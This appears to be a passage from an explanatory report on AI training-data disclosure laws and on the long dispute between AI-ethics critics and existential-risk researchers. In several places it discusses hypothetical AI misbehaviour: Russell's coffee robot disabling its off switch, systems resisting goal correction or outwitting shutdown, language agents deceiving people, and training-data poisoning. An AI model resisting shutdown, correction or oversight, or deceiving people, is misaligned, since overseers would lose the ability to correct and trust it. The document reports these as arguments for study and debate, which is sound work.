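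Many of the summaries contain little that anyone could act on. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none named the websites the developer had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the edition, which a writer would need in order to look up whether it contained a particular page. On the lab's own scale, summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to smaller or public projects, including Apertus and two models from the French company Pleias.

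On 1 September the Commission announced that it had requested information from more than 30 companies, a possible first step towards formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* says the requests concerned copyright and included the training summaries.

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires less. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have posted one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds Anthropic's the most detailed, but concludes that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to help anyone change how companies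 train their models.

Both laws also differ from a datasheet in timing. Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to answer the datasheet's questions while they could still change the dataset, whereas the laws let a company write its summary after training has finished.

xAI sued California in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, and that the law also forces it to speak. A company's choice of data may well be worth hiding from competitors, but that is a stronger objection to a full datasheet than to a high-level summary. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not decide whether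 it was constitutional. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

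## What the early critics and existential-risk researchers said of each other

Datasheets and disclosure laws deal with systems that companies have built or are about to build, but another group of researchers worried mainly about systems that did not exist yet. They feared that a very capable system might pursue goals that people had not intended and could no longer correct. They called this an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

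Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the fear in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. To add invented numbers, suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%. Disabling the off switch raises that to 99%, so the robot has a reason to disable it even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Most other goals create similar reasons to gather money, computers or influence. If a system planned much better than people do, people might be unable to stop it and fix a mistake in its goal.

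The existential-risk argument depends on a machine that pursues goals persistently and competently, whether or not it is conscious or hostile. The best-known early critics did not see language models as machines of this kind.

### Near-term and long-term camps

The two groups disagreed before large language models existed. Gebru told Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk, and that he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. In June 2016 Kate Crawford argued in *The New York Times* that fear of superintelligent machines distracted from discrimination by software already in use, and that its loudest proponents were affluent white men.

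Several researchers tried to bring the camps together. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists". He thought a more important division was between people who build AI because it interests them and people who want it to benefit society. He argued that presentists and futurists in the second group could support the same research norms and policies. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI in many cases, because officials and computer scientists were more interested in it.

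Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2019 that the split was a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. Research on making systems reliable and understandable, for example, helps with both.

In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four different things: how advanced the technology is, how long its effects last, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. Neither label fits a government's use of today's face recognition to crush its opponents, because the technology is current but its effects could be extreme and last for generations.

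All five worked at or alongside centres that study existential risk, so these particular peace offers came from one side.

### Russell's parrots

The two sides at first agreed more about language models than their later quarrel suggests. In an email of September 2020, Russell praised Bender and Koller's octopus paper and mocked "randomized parrots". A month later, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors submitted a paper with a very similar phrase in its title. The resemblance does not prove that one phrase came from the other. But Russell's email shows that someone could fear future AI and still think little of GPT-3. He expected dangerous systems to require further breakthroughs, including a real understanding of language.

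Others took language models more seriously as a source of both kinds of harm. In March 2021, the month the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared, Zachary Kenton, Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind published "Alignment of Language Agents". They argued that a system trained on a badly chosen objective could deceive or manipulate people even if it could only write text. Weidinger led DeepMind's catalogue of risks later that year.

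### Gebru against effective altruism

Relations were much worse by late 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and some of its richest donors had given large sums to research on existential risk. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru accused these donors of funding the danger they claimed to prevent. It came out on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of one such donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed shortly before.

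Gebru argued that wealthy believers in a coming superintelligence had funded companies that promised to build it safely. One of these, OpenAI, set off a race to build ever larger models when it released GPT-3. Those models produced the harms she and her co-authors had predicted, while the word "safety" attracted students and money. She reported that Anthropic had raised $704 million the year before, mostly from effective altruists, and that a conference workshop on AI safety was offering $100,000 in prizes with FTX money. As an alternative, she pointed to Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for Māori people under a licence meant to ensure that Māori people benefit first from their data.

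Her evidence about funding is concrete, but it does not show that effective altruism caused the race. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had all built models several times the size of GPT-2 before GPT-3 came out. Two of her main examples of harmful systems, Galactica and Stable Diffusion, came from Meta and Stability AI, neither of which came out of the movement. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was a prominent sceptic about existential risk. At most, the movement's money sped up a race that companies also had commercial reasons to join.

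Effective altruists who discussed the article online were divided. One proposed a database of misinformation about the movement, and another thought that would be a waste of time. A third accepted Gebru's case about present harms but thought she was wrong to infer that investors controlled the safety research. This reader suggested that the best way to refute her was to work on the harms she had listed.

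### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell, Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. The letter's first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper. In EMSNow's reprint, *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, the footnote supports a sentence about the "profound risks" of systems with "human-competitive intelligence".

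The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support a claim about the risks of AI systems with human-competitive intelligence. Emily Bender objected that the paper was about language models, not hypothetical systems of that kind. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing people implied only that they endorsed the sentence in question. But Bender and her co-authors did not endorse the sentence that cited them, so her complaint was justified. The letter also said that not even the creators of the new systems could reliably control them. Bender replied that the creators could control ChatGPT by not making it so easy to use.

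The paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, as the table shows.

| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Stop training them for at least six months | Regulate what companies choose to build, not just how fast they go |
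| Synthetic text and images | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |
| Harm from a system | Legal liability | Hold its builders accountable for what it produces |
| Openness | Audits and certification | Make companies disclose training data and model designs |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Nor academics who depend on industry money; include workers, artists and migrants |
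| Main danger | "Digital minds" that nobody can control | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and concentrated power |

The two columns are fairly similar on policy, except for the pause. The authors objected mostly to the last row. They thought talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They blamed this talk on longtermism, which they called a "dangerous ideology". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority because most people may live then.

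They also wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms", which is an overstatement. The signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda, and had called for liability. Not everyone who signed shared the institute's outlook. Many of the 37 signatories who later explained their reasons to researchers did not expect a pause and were not mainly worried about extinction. Their concerns included false information, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

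PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor listed. The donation gave critics a reason to suspect a rival's motives, but it does little to explain why Bengio or Russell signed.

### Hinton and the extinction statement

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely. Jennifer Korn reported for CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on machines that were getting smarter than people and might take control. When CNN asked him in the same round of interviews about the concerns that had led to Gebru losing her job at Google, Hinton replied that they were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over.

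Margaret Mitchell was angry that Geoffrey Hinton had not spoken up while he had influence at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. She told the press that he was privileged to be able to ignore present discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography, and that he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off" (Fortune, 2023). Meredith Whittaker thought it stunning that anyone could call the harms minorities were already suffering less than existential.

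Hinton used "existential" as Musk had with Gebru in 2015, to mean a threat to everyone, whereas Whittaker meant a threat to the lives of particular people. He told PBS that he also worried about nearer dangers such as fake news, polarisation and unemployment. He did not support the pause, which he called "utterly unrealistic", according to another report in Fortune (2023).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the group, said that societies could deal with several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. In *Scientific American* that August, Bender and Alex Hanna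 dismissed talk of human extinction as hype and urged officials to deal with wrongful arrests, surveillance and other harms that had already happened.

Company heads risked little by signing, since the statement proposed no restrictions. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares it with an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. By the end of that month, Hinton and Bengio had signed the later statement, but no leader of an AI company had. This is some evidence that the critics were right to suspect the companies, but also that their suspicion should not extend to the scientists.

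### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru developed her criticism of the movement with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, "The TESCREAL bundle", used an acronym for seven overlapping movements.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, libertarian kind of transhumanism from around 1990 |
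| Singularitarianism | Machines that improve themselves will soon transform the world |
| Cosmism | People and intelligent machines should spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better (many of this online community also fear AI) |
| Effective altruism | Donors should use evidence to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a moral priority |

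Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym was needed because listing every movement linked to each person in the paper had become unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example, the philosopher who did most to popularise the fear of superintelligence, has ties to several of them.

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody should try to build "artificial general intelligence", a system meant to do anything, because it has no defined job and so engineers cannot test it properly. Engineers can test whether a bridge or a speech recogniser works safely because they know what it is supposed to do. Gebru and Torres separately trace the wish to create superior beings back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that its prejudices survive among people who now want to build artificial general intelligence.

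Some of the critics' historical evidence is uncomfortable for the movements. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about intelligence that he had written in 1996. Gebru has also cited a score that effective altruists devised to rate people partly by IQ, according to *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, a listener's notes on one of her lectures.

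One strong reply is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, decades before most of the seven movements existed, and Russell's coffee robot argument does not depend on any view about improving the human race. The fear does not require longtermism either. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill the 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, without counting future people. A person could dispute the 1%, but that dispute would be about machines rather than eugenics.

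Other critics object to grouping these movements together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the idea of TESCREAL resembled a conspiracy theory and left out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that the movements share members and history but disagree about a great deal. On AI, for example, the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. The acronym is reasonable shorthand for a social network with shared donors, but a poor guide to what any one person in it believes.

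The engineering argument has held up better, and some existential-risk researchers share its premise. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in July 2026 that researchers can test whether a system behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Dotiwalla concluded that the world needs the option to slow down, while Gebru and Torres want researchers to build only systems with defined tasks.

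### Where the critics stood in late 2026

Gebru now describes the warnings about existential risk largely as a business strategy. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed voluntary safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that she told interviewers that week that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In her November interview with Duran, she described the companies as promising utopia if "the good guys" control the technology and warning of an apocalypse if they do not. She added that "magical machine gods don't exist".

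The voluntary standards the companies signed fit her charge well. But although the charge explains why a company might welcome talk of catastrophe, it doesn't show whether a catastrophe is possible. It also doesn't explain Hinton's behaviour well, since he left Google to speak freely.

Bender (2026) makes the more basic objection, in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a 1955 grant proposal to unite a mixture of research problems and appeal to a funder. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text. She thinks the shared label makes these separate systems, built for separate purposes, look like one thing that can learn flexibly.

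She is right about many of the examples, and forecasts about "AI" in general are often too vague to assess. But her description no longer fits the leading language models, because a single model can translate, write software and prove theorems. The existential-risk argument also doesn't depend on the word "AI", since it applies to any sufficiently capable system that pursues goals.

Mitchell has moved closer to the existential-risk researchers on one practical question. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risk to people grows as they hand more control to a system. They opposed building systems that can write and run their own code without human limits. Many people who fear superintelligence also oppose building such systems, but Mitchell and her colleagues reached that position without assuming superintelligence.

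### The statements of July and November 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one immediately.

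The Stochastic Parrots paper lists four authors, none of whom appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the GitHub user akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list of signatories. Their absence means little, because the statement was for company employees, and Gebru and Bender were not eligible. But several people who had published early warnings about language models did sign, including Weidinger and Kenton, now at Google, and Dawn Song of Meta, who helped show that models memorise private data. Jack Clark, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper and later a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed.

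In her published comment, Weidinger objected to "a mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or "the technology serving the public interest", much as a member of the Stochastic Parrots group could have. She did not mention extinction.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was open to outsiders, on 18 November, before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The statement accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and employees while racing to build AI that improves itself. It also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

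Gebru had made similar accusations about safety and money in 2022, but neither she nor the other three authors were among the roughly 90 signatories displayed at the launch. Torres was among them, as were people from the movements that "TESCREAL" describes, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on DeepMind's catalogue of risks, were also listed. Signatories did not have to agree about extinction, since the statement mainly concerns the gap between one company's warnings and its conduct.

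The critics also have different complaints about Anthropic. When the company loosened its main safety policy in early 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which Crawford and Whittaker founded, said the policy had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. The November signatories, by contrast, wanted the company to keep the policy's promises.

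## Whether concern for present harms and concern for existential risk compete

The early critics' most common complaint about concern with existential risk is that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. Joy Buolamwini, co-author of Gender Shades, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical dangers as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Others said this concern hijacks public debate. The distraction argument therefore combines three claims, about what the public worries about, where money and talent go, and what lawmakers do. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

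All three are hard to test because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose foundations spend $100 million a year on the problems of AI, $80 million of it on present harms. Fear of extinction then attracts new donors, total spending rises to $300 million, and half goes to present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the amount has risen to $150 million. Work on present harms has gained $70 million if the new donors would otherwise have given nothing, but has lost $130 million if they would otherwise have given it all of their $200 million.

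### Public attention

The worry about attention is plausible because catastrophes make good stories. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, which doesn't mean that they describe the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines and their opening sentences about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI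 could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
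| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe. Only the −0.42 from Study 2 suggests that they also made present harms seem less serious. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after they corrected for testing so many, this result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger Study 3, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as Study 2's is therefore unlikely among the Americans in Study 3, but only Study 2 included British participants.

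Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps many of them never took that possibility seriously enough for it to compete with their other concerns.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weak evidence about institutions. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, while a newspaper has limited front-page space and a parliament has limited sitting days. Five headlines also do not show what months of coverage would do. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"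 come at the expense of present problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on a non-experimental analysis published on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and disclosed leaning toward the existential-risk side. Google searches for "AI ethics" rose after spring 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. With general interest in AI held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most topics there was no clear relationship. The analyst called this weak evidence, since other events could have driven both kinds of search, but it gives little support to the idea that interest in one subject reduced interest in the other.

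### Money and talent

The same analysis covered grants from two large American foundations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

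These grants show little more than that funding did not suddenly collapse. Foundations take months to decide, so a shift in opinion in the spring might not have affected grants that August. Ford also had a long record of supporting work on social justice and was probably among the donors least likely to switch to existential risk. A new donor with no such record would be a better test.

Competition for talent is even harder to measure. When Gebru complained in 2022 that the word "safety" attracted students, she was making a claim about what those students would otherwise have studied. Counting the people in each field can't test that claim, because some of the students might have worked on bias and others might have built larger models.

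### Law and policy

Swoboda and colleagues set out the political version of the argument step by step. According to its supporters, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

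If talk of existential risk has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute almost every step of the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives had long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

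One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but not that present harms got as much attention as they would have otherwise. The comparison with tobacco also doesn't explain why, if executives normally play risks down, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction. The critics were suspicious because these executives had signed it.

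The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which leave local air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence, but bias in a language model is less local than air pollution when companies sell the same model in a hundred countries.

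Some lawmakers also made the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords report that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but they said such fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He now thinks the two coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Both lost when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

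The argument that fear of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda fits this record badly. The weaker claim that particular choices can involve a trade-off is still tenable. Swoboda and colleagues accept it, since removing biased text from a dataset, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Who writes papers with whom

The two groups might work apart even if neither takes funding from the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this separation. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms associated with AI safety and 102 associated with AI ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

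Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. By this measure 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors by combining the scores of their papers.

They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links between co-authors that stayed within one camp. It was 83.1%. The figures for each camp imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, only about half the links would have stayed within one.

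The sorting method itself produces some of this gap, because a paper that links two authors also counts towards both their scores. Suppose two people have three papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss decides each paper's subject. If each person's camp is the subject of most of their papers, they will be in the same camp 62.5% of the time, even though neither has any preference. If two of the three papers are joint, the figure is 75%. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled, but shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers, so the comparison does not correct for that effect.

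They describe the links within a camp as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but they can't have sorted everyone this way. An author with only safety papers can't have written with an author who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would appear in both records. The 17 crossing links must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom they presumably assigned to the nearer camp. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record.

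The terms are also a rough guide. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any paper. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety terms wrongly flagged 41% of the papers on other subjects, and the ethics terms wrongly flagged 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the rest were still assigned to a camp based on the terms. "Safety" here often has little to do with extinction. The model's instructions included an example of a safety paper about a method for making language models produce less harmful content, the kind of method Gehman and colleagues were testing in 2020.

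The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the camps, but the table of results gives this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two camps. When the camp labels are assigned at random, the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few prolific people connect everyone in a network like this. An ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author (16.9%) than of another ethics author (15.0%).

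The two groups of researchers are probably somewhat separate, though less than the 83.1% figure suggests, and being separate doesn't mean they compete. Two fairness researchers who apply to the same foundation may be friends and co-authors, yet they compete more directly with each other than either does with someone who studies superintelligence. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work.

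### Shared mechanisms

Several of the early warnings describe mechanisms that also appear in arguments about existential risk.

| Mechanism | Present harm | Feared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data nobody can inspect | Models repeat abuse and private details | Someone tampers with the data unnoticed |
| Optimising the wrong measure | Social media feeds promote anger because it holds attention | A system pursues a mistaken goal and resists correction |
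| Racing | Companies release products before testing them properly | Companies or states neglect safety in far more powerful systems |
| Concentrated power | A few companies shape what billions of people read | A government that nobody can remove |
| Misplaced trust | Lawyers cite invented cases | Officials hand over control of weapons or power grids |

The first row shows how closely the two concerns can connect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) mentions a drug-dosing system in which making 8% of the training data faulty changed the recommended dose by more than 75% for half the patients. A developer would find it hard to notice such tampering without being able to read the training data, a problem the critics call documentation debt.

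A social media feed that ranks posts by time spent will put an angry post that people read for five minutes above a calm one they read for four. Researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk would both say that the company chose the wrong measure. They disagree about whether someone can correct the mistake. The company can change its ranking at any time, whereas Stuart Russell's hypothetical robot, told to fetch coffee, has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

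Freire and colleagues describe a theory that humans evolved to see minds too readily, because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Readers who see a mind behind a chatbot's sentences may therefore misplace their trust, believing a false answer now and later giving a more capable system more control than it deserves.

Some people infer from this overlap that nobody needs to study superintelligence separately. They argue that if AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or credulous, dealing with those failings is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that someone has to study possible catastrophes to find out which failings matter most. They add that if every accident counts as human failure, blaming human failings is true but useless. Their reply is persuasive. A law that makes companies publish their training data could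 help both camps, but engineers would still need to learn how to correct a system that resists correction.

Remedies for present harms can also conflict with remedies for existential risk. A company that publishes a model's parameters lets outsiders check it for bias without asking permission, as the early critics did with GPT-2. But the company can then no longer withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

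### Whether present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think the connection goes beyond a common cause. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one. In one of their examples, recommendation software spreads falsehoods and deepens political divisions, and a divided public copes worse with a pandemic.

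Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance this century of a pandemic that would destroy civilisation if governments failed to contain it. If they have a 90% chance of containing it, the risk of catastrophe is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If public mistrust lowers their chance to 80%, the risk doubles to 1% without any AI system attacking anyone.

They describe similar paths from rivalry over AI to nuclear war, and from surveillance to a permanent dictatorship, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Their case for a path through climate change is weaker. They write that training a single language model emits 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, but that figure is a rounded version of Strubell's estimate for an architecture search, which was about 88 times too high.

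Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the fullest account of how such harms might combine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals control networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official information, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

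How likely this is depends on how strongly the disruptions reinforce each other. Five independent disruptions, each with a 10% chance, would all happen about once in 100,000 cases. If the first has a 10% chance and each one that happens raises the chance of the next to 50%, all five would happen about once in 160 cases. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating these probabilities to later studies.

She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that the world is that complicated,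 and that researchers should build simulations and look for early warning signs. That is sensible, but until someone does this research, almost any bad news could count as evidence for the theory. Her example of a simultaneous attack on three continents is also too large to be a modest shock, so it is closer to a decisive catastrophe than her definition suggests.

Someone who fears superintelligence could accept all of this and still object that even a healthy, united society could not withstand it. Reducing polarisation would then be worthwhile but leave the main danger in place. Someone who works on present harms could object that a wrongful arrest is an injustice whether or not it brings the end of civilisation closer, and that it would be strange to rank victims by how much their suffering endangers everyone else.

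Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a more modest argument that does not depend on extinction. They think attention to vivid catastrophes and single incidents hides harm that builds up through daily use. They imagine a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, so a tester who reads one at a time will find nothing wrong, but over several months the replies may make other explanations harder to consider.

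This is a distraction argument about testing, and it also applies to the early critics' own methods. Gehman and colleagues, for instance, scored continuations of at most 20 tokens. Li and colleagues offer the chatbot case only as an illustration, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly made people less lonely. Effects may also differ between people, as they do with social media. One study of teenagers linked social media use to better moods in some and worse moods in others.

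### The disagreements that remain

People who argue about existential risk mostly disagree about what will happen and why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looked for the root disagreements. About 66% of these concerned forecasts or causes, 19% current facts and 11% values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious mistake.

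Events can at least correct forecasts. The mathematical results of 2026 have already refuted the view that language models can only rearrange what people have written, which some early critics relied on when they dismissed talk of powerful AI. But a system can prove theorems without having goals of its own, so these results settle only part of the question.

Researchers also disagree about whether people could simply stop. Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that the best opportunities to intervene come before a superintelligence exists, since afterwards it could probably outwit anyone who tried to switch it off. Gebru, who calls for systems with defined tasks, would also rather intervene early. But a company or country that holds back may expect a rival to go ahead, which is a difficulty for all of them.

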